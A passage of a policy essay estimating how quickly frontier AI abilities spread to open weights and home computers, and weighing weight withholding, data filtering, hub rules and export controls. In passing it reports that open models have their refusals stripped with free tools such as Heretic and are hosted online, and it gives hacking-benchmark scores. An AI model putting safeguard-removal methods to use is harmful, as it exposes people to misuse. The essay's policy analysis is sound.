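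Unlike inference, training has to be paid for only once if the developer publishes the weights. Pilz and colleagues begin by assuming that people have only the abilities of models they train themselves, and treat publication as an exception, but home users rely almost entirely on published models. A commenter on AI Impacts' blog says a single training run can take an ability from nobody having it to anyone with the weights being able to use it a lot, and thinks the absolute cost of inference matters most after that.

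Someone with a fixed graphics card is limited by memory rather than money. For them, the access effect means that a given ability needs less memory each year. The performance effect still favours companies, which can use the same savings to run larger models or more copies.

Hobbyists' work is public, so companies can use it too. vLLM now offers the importance matrix from llama.cpp, and Moonshot trained Kimi K2 with Muon, which came out of the NanoGPT speedrun. An improvement that every laboratory can use brings new abilities sooner to both closed and open models, so it may not shorten the lag between them. Data centres have little use for offloading, however, so nearly all of its benefit goes to people with small machines.

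### Three steps from the frontier to a home computer

| Step | Typical delay | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| From a closed frontier model to open weights of similar ability | 3 to 10 months | Laboratories that publish weights, most of them Chinese, and their governments |
| From published weights to a file that runs | Often the same day on servers; one week to two months or more at home | Model companies and the server projects; at home, llama.cpp's maintainers and whoever writes the code |
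| From a running file to common hardware | Roughly 4 to 20 months | Laboratories that train small models, chip makers, and people who write quantization and offloading software |

The delays come from measurements in earlier sections. The last is the least certain because it depends on the difference between two disputed lags.

Volunteers mostly influence the home half of the second step and part of the third. Someone who rents a server avoids nearly all of the work that volunteers influence. TechInformed reports that Moonshot's page for Kimi K3 recommends three server programs, vLLM, SGLang and TokenSpeed. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* reports that the company also published fast attention kernels and a library for moving data between chips in mixture-of-experts models. Hackers can use this software too.

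### Four halvings of memory

Suppose a laboratory publishes a model with a trillion weights, and someone wants the same ability on one 32 GB gaming card. At 0.54 bytes per weight,

1 trillion × 0.54 bytes = 540 GB, and 540 ÷ 32 = 17

The model is 17 times too large, which is about four halvings (2⁴ = 16). If the memory needed for a given ability halves every H months, the wait is

months = H × log₂(memory needed ÷ memory available)

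| Case | Times too large | Halvings | H = 4 | H = 6 | H = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trillion weights, 32 GB card | 17 | 4.1 | 16 months | 24 months | 37 months |
| The same, leaving room for the cache and overhead | 24 | 4.6 | 18 | 27 | 41 |
| The same model at 16 bits, whole card | 63 | 6.0 | 24 | 36 | 54 |
| Trillion weights, card plus 128 GB of ordinary memory | 3.4 | 1.8 | 7 | 11 | 16 |

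All three values of H are assumptions. Nine months is the halving time for image classifiers, but that figure is for computation in training and not for memory in inference. A rough check on language models gives nearly the same answer. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights, and 33 months later people were running a 13-billion-weight LLaMA that beat it on most benchmarks:

33 ÷ log₂(175 ÷ 13) = 8.8 months

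GPT-3 is a poor guide to the present, though. If home models trail the largest open ones by 4 to 20 months, as measurements suggest, two or three years seems too long a wait to assume for every large model.

Part of the difference is that later models can have the same ability with fewer weights than the first model that had it. Qwen3.6 27B, for example, nearly ties with the much larger DeepSeek V4 Flash. Benchmarks also make small models look better than they are. Six months seems a reasonable middle value, and the estimates below use it unless noted otherwise.

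For a patient user, offloading experts to ordinary memory saves 2.3 halvings, or 14 months at the middle rate (last row of the table). The model then runs much more slowly than it would on the card.

### One-off gains and yearly rates

Going from 16 bits to about 4 is a one-off gain that removes 1.9 halvings, worth 8, 11 or 17 months in the three cases. A change in the yearly rate, by contrast, affects every later halving. If H rises from 6 months to 7, a model four halvings away arrives four months later, and one eight halvings away arrives eight months later.

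If a one-off gain arrives late, it delays the spread of abilities by a limited amount. Suppose llama.cpp had never existed and a company had brought 4-bit models to laptops some months later. Each ability would have been delayed at most until the company's program appeared, or by 11 months, whichever was shorter. The 11-month limit applies because the gain is worth 11 months, after which a model small enough to run at 16 bits would have arrived. Abilities that reached open models after the company's program appeared would not have been delayed at all.

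Offloading gives one example of how late that program might have been. SGLang began computing experts on the ordinary processor 20 months after Fiddler introduced the method. GPTQ appeared in October 2022, so the same delay would put the program in June 2024, 15 months after llama.cpp. On those assumptions, the hobbyists of 2023 brought a given ability to laptops up to 11 months sooner, and the advantage would have ended by mid-2024. Owners of good graphics cards would have lost much less without the hobbyists, because academic 4-bit methods already ran on those cards.

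One example is weak evidence for a figure of 20 months. Companies might have moved faster if home users had been asking for the software, or they might never have moved if llama.cpp hadn't shown that such users existed. Each chip maker might also have written a program only for its own chips, and chip makers don't always write good code, as with Intel's slow kernels for its server processors.

Only the remaining delay would affect a model published today. Suppose that without the hobbyists, companies had by now built software for home computers, but it was somewhat worse and they updated it more slowly.

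| Assumption | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for a given ability halves every | 4 months | 6 months | 9 months |
| Support for a new model takes longer by | 0.5 months | 1 month | 2 months |
| Nobody matched the K-quants | Somebody did: 0 | 1.3 months | 1.9 months |
| Memory needs fall more slowly | No change: 0 | By 5%: 1.3 months | By 10%: 4.1 months |
| Total delay to a trillion-weight ability on a 32 GB card | 0.5 months | 3.6 months | 8 months |
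| Wait with the hobbyists | 16 months | 24 months | 37 months |

The K-quant row comes from Kurt's tests, in which a K-quant at 4.00 bits per weight had the same average score as the plain Q4_0 format at 4.64. That saves 14% of the memory, or 0.2 halvings. This estimate is slightly generous because the smaller file did worse at mathematics, but it excludes any gain from the importance matrix. The 5% and 10% are guesses. They are small because laboratories, not volunteers, train the better small models that account for most of the fall in memory. The support row assumes that people elsewhere would otherwise have done the work of llama.cpp's paid staff, which is plausible now that companies employ many of its developers.

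A delay of three or four months would make the wait about 15% longer. That estimate is more likely to be too low than too high, because the table leaves out offloading, which helps anyone with plenty of ordinary memory more than the K-quants do. Academics would have developed the method for offloading anyway, but they probably wouldn't have made it a simple option in a free program. But AI agents can now write kernels and much of the code needed to support models, so volunteers would be easier to replace in 2026 than they were in 2023.

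For an attacker who rents hardware, the middle estimate of the slowdown is close to zero, because the server programs supported K3 from the first day.

### Publishing the weights

Refusing to publish a model has more effect than refusing at any other step. Pilz and colleagues suggest that developers give the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) propose tiers between fully open and fully closed, with a model's tier depending on how safe its developer has shown it to be.

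Moonshot has adopted its own rule. According to Maier, the company doesn't want open weights to extend what the most capable hacking models can do, and it says K3.1 Pro remains behind closed models that have been public for at least three months. If every laboratory followed this rule, defenders could rely on having three months between the release of a closed model and the release of open weights that match it. But faster closed releases in the United States would then permit faster open releases in China. Moonshot also judges its own compliance, partly on a test that outsiders can't run.

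Governments could impose a rule, but China's government, which has the most influence here, hasn't settled its position. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, takes this as a sign that Beijing wants both but hasn't decided how to balance them.

The United States has more power over models that companies host. On June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it temporarily switched the models off for everyone. Such an order couldn't work on a model that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*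 that controls can still help, but only at the right points in the chain.

American courts might also object to regulation of model weights. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether weights count as speech, but recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing scheme.

### Filtering the training data

A laboratory that wants to publish a model can try to leave out its dangerous abilities. Moonshot found that K3.1 Pro got better at hacking as it trained the model further, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Maier attributes this to security material in the general training data and to some of the later practice tasks, which involved security. Moonshot left both out of the training for the version it published and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

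It then tested both versions on recent flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections on. The model got the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to run code of its choice. The unfiltered version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the published one 81%. K3 had solved 33.3%, according to Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026).

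Filtering therefore removed 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the model had gained, or about a sixth. K3.1 Pro's weights came out 100 days after K3's, so if the gain had been steady, filtering set the model back about 17 days. This is a rough estimate, because progress probably wasn't steady and scores near a test's maximum understate differences. The filtered model still matched Mythos 5 on the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks.

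More thorough filtering might do better, but Moonshot's test suggests that much of the ability comes with skill at programming, which a laboratory can't remove without ruining the product. A group with enough rented hardware could also train the missing material back in. Moonshot reports that a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7% on the same test, so an attacker who cares about the difference can download that model instead.

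It was still worth doing, because Moonshot has not reported any loss in ordinary coding, and few other laboratories have published a comparison of the same model with and without the data.

### Rules for model hubs

Most people get open models from Hugging Face, so its rules reach more users than any one laboratory's. Its content policy forbids models meant for breaking into systems or writing malicious code. But in July it hosted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicate that someone had removed their safeguards, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

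*Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of the same investigation, reports that Hugging Face applied the policy in early October by taking down a version of GLM-5.3 that its uploader advertised for offensive hacking. Other models by the same uploader stayed up, including a copy of GLM-5.3 that supposedly refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

Stricter enforcement would mainly slow down the least skilled users, because others could still download the original GLM-5.3, which is a legitimate upload, and remove its refusals with free tools. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote one of these tools, Heretic, says most of the demand comes from legitimate research. The security expert Alan Woodward wants Hugging Face to discuss its hosting rules but accepts that professionals use unrestricted models to investigate flaws. A ban on all models with their safeguards removed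 would affect those professionals too.

US policymakers are considering broader measures, such as making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that sanctions are "on the table", according to an article in Lawfare. Such measures would cut off many American businesses that run these models openly. They would hinder criminals less, since people can copy published weights to other sites and run them on machines with no internet connection, as Forkast notes about Kimi K3.

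### Why restricting inference software would achieve little

Even if hobbyists' software speeds up the spread slightly, restricting llama.cpp would probably do little to slow it, because anyone could go on copying the published code and the underlying methods are in academic papers. The programs that matter most for hacking are server programs, which cloud companies depend on. Individuals can also write a replacement quickly. The developer antirez wrote a program to run DeepSeek V4 Flash within about two and a half weeks of the model's release.

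Even if a ban worked and left attackers with a plain program five times slower, which is about the gap between llama.cpp and MemVanta, the memory-saving program, when generating text, the higher cost would hardly deter a ransomware gang. One long run of GLM-5.2 on a simulated network cost about $46 in July, and five times that is about $230.

The harm would fall on everyone else. Hegghammer couldn't check sensitive documents on his own machine, hospitals and law firms would lose a way to keep records in-house, and owners of AMD and Intel hardware would lose most of their software. Requiring identity verification for each user would do similar damage. An essay in Just Security raises the same objection to export controls on open models, arguing that they would destroy open access and do little about domestic misuse.

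### A head start for defenders

If dangerous abilities spread within months whatever anyone does about software, the best use of those months is defence. Anthropic took this approach with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026 so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

Pilz and colleagues had proposed the general idea in 2023. Large developers keep their lead as older abilities spread, so they can use their better models to find weaknesses before others can exploit them with worse ones. The large developers can also run far more copies, which helps even when the gap in quality is small.

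The benefit of the head start depends on the slowest step in the repair. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) divides the repair into detecting a flaw, verifying it, coordinating a response and getting the fix to users. Models like Mythos speed up detection, but a hospital still has to install the update. A published fix can also help attackers, as GLM-5.3's Firefox attacks showed. A programme that finds thousands of flaws could therefore put anyone slow to update at risk for a time.

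Glasswing also leaves out most defenders, which is the strongest argument for openness. Hugging Face points out that keeping code secret protects it less than it used to, because AI is getting better at working out what a compiled program does. Many old devices run code that nobody maintains, and open models let anyone audit it. They also let an organisation search its own systems for vulnerabilities without sending the results to an outside company. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but its reasoning doesn't depend on that.

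According to another essay in Just Security, most governments, universities and start-ups will never be able to train a frontier model, and they can't all afford to rely on closed ones. If American companies stopped publishing weights, these users would turn to Chinese models, so the main effect would be to change whose models they used. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) calls for the United States to invest in safer open models for that reason. In an industry letter, NVIDIA, Microsoft, Meta and many others warned against "premature restrictions". OpenAI and Google signed soon afterwards, while Anthropic and Amazon had not, according to ComplexDiscovery. Several signatories sell the chips or hosting that open models need, but that doesn't invalidate the point about substitution.

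These arguments are strongest for hacking, where a defender with the same model can find and fix the same flaw, and weaker where attack is inherently easier than defence. In biology, for example, Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very good model may not find a cure for a toxin that a somewhat weaker one helped to design. In that case a head start of a few months would help little, and the only reliable safeguard would be for every laboratory with such a model to keep its weights private.
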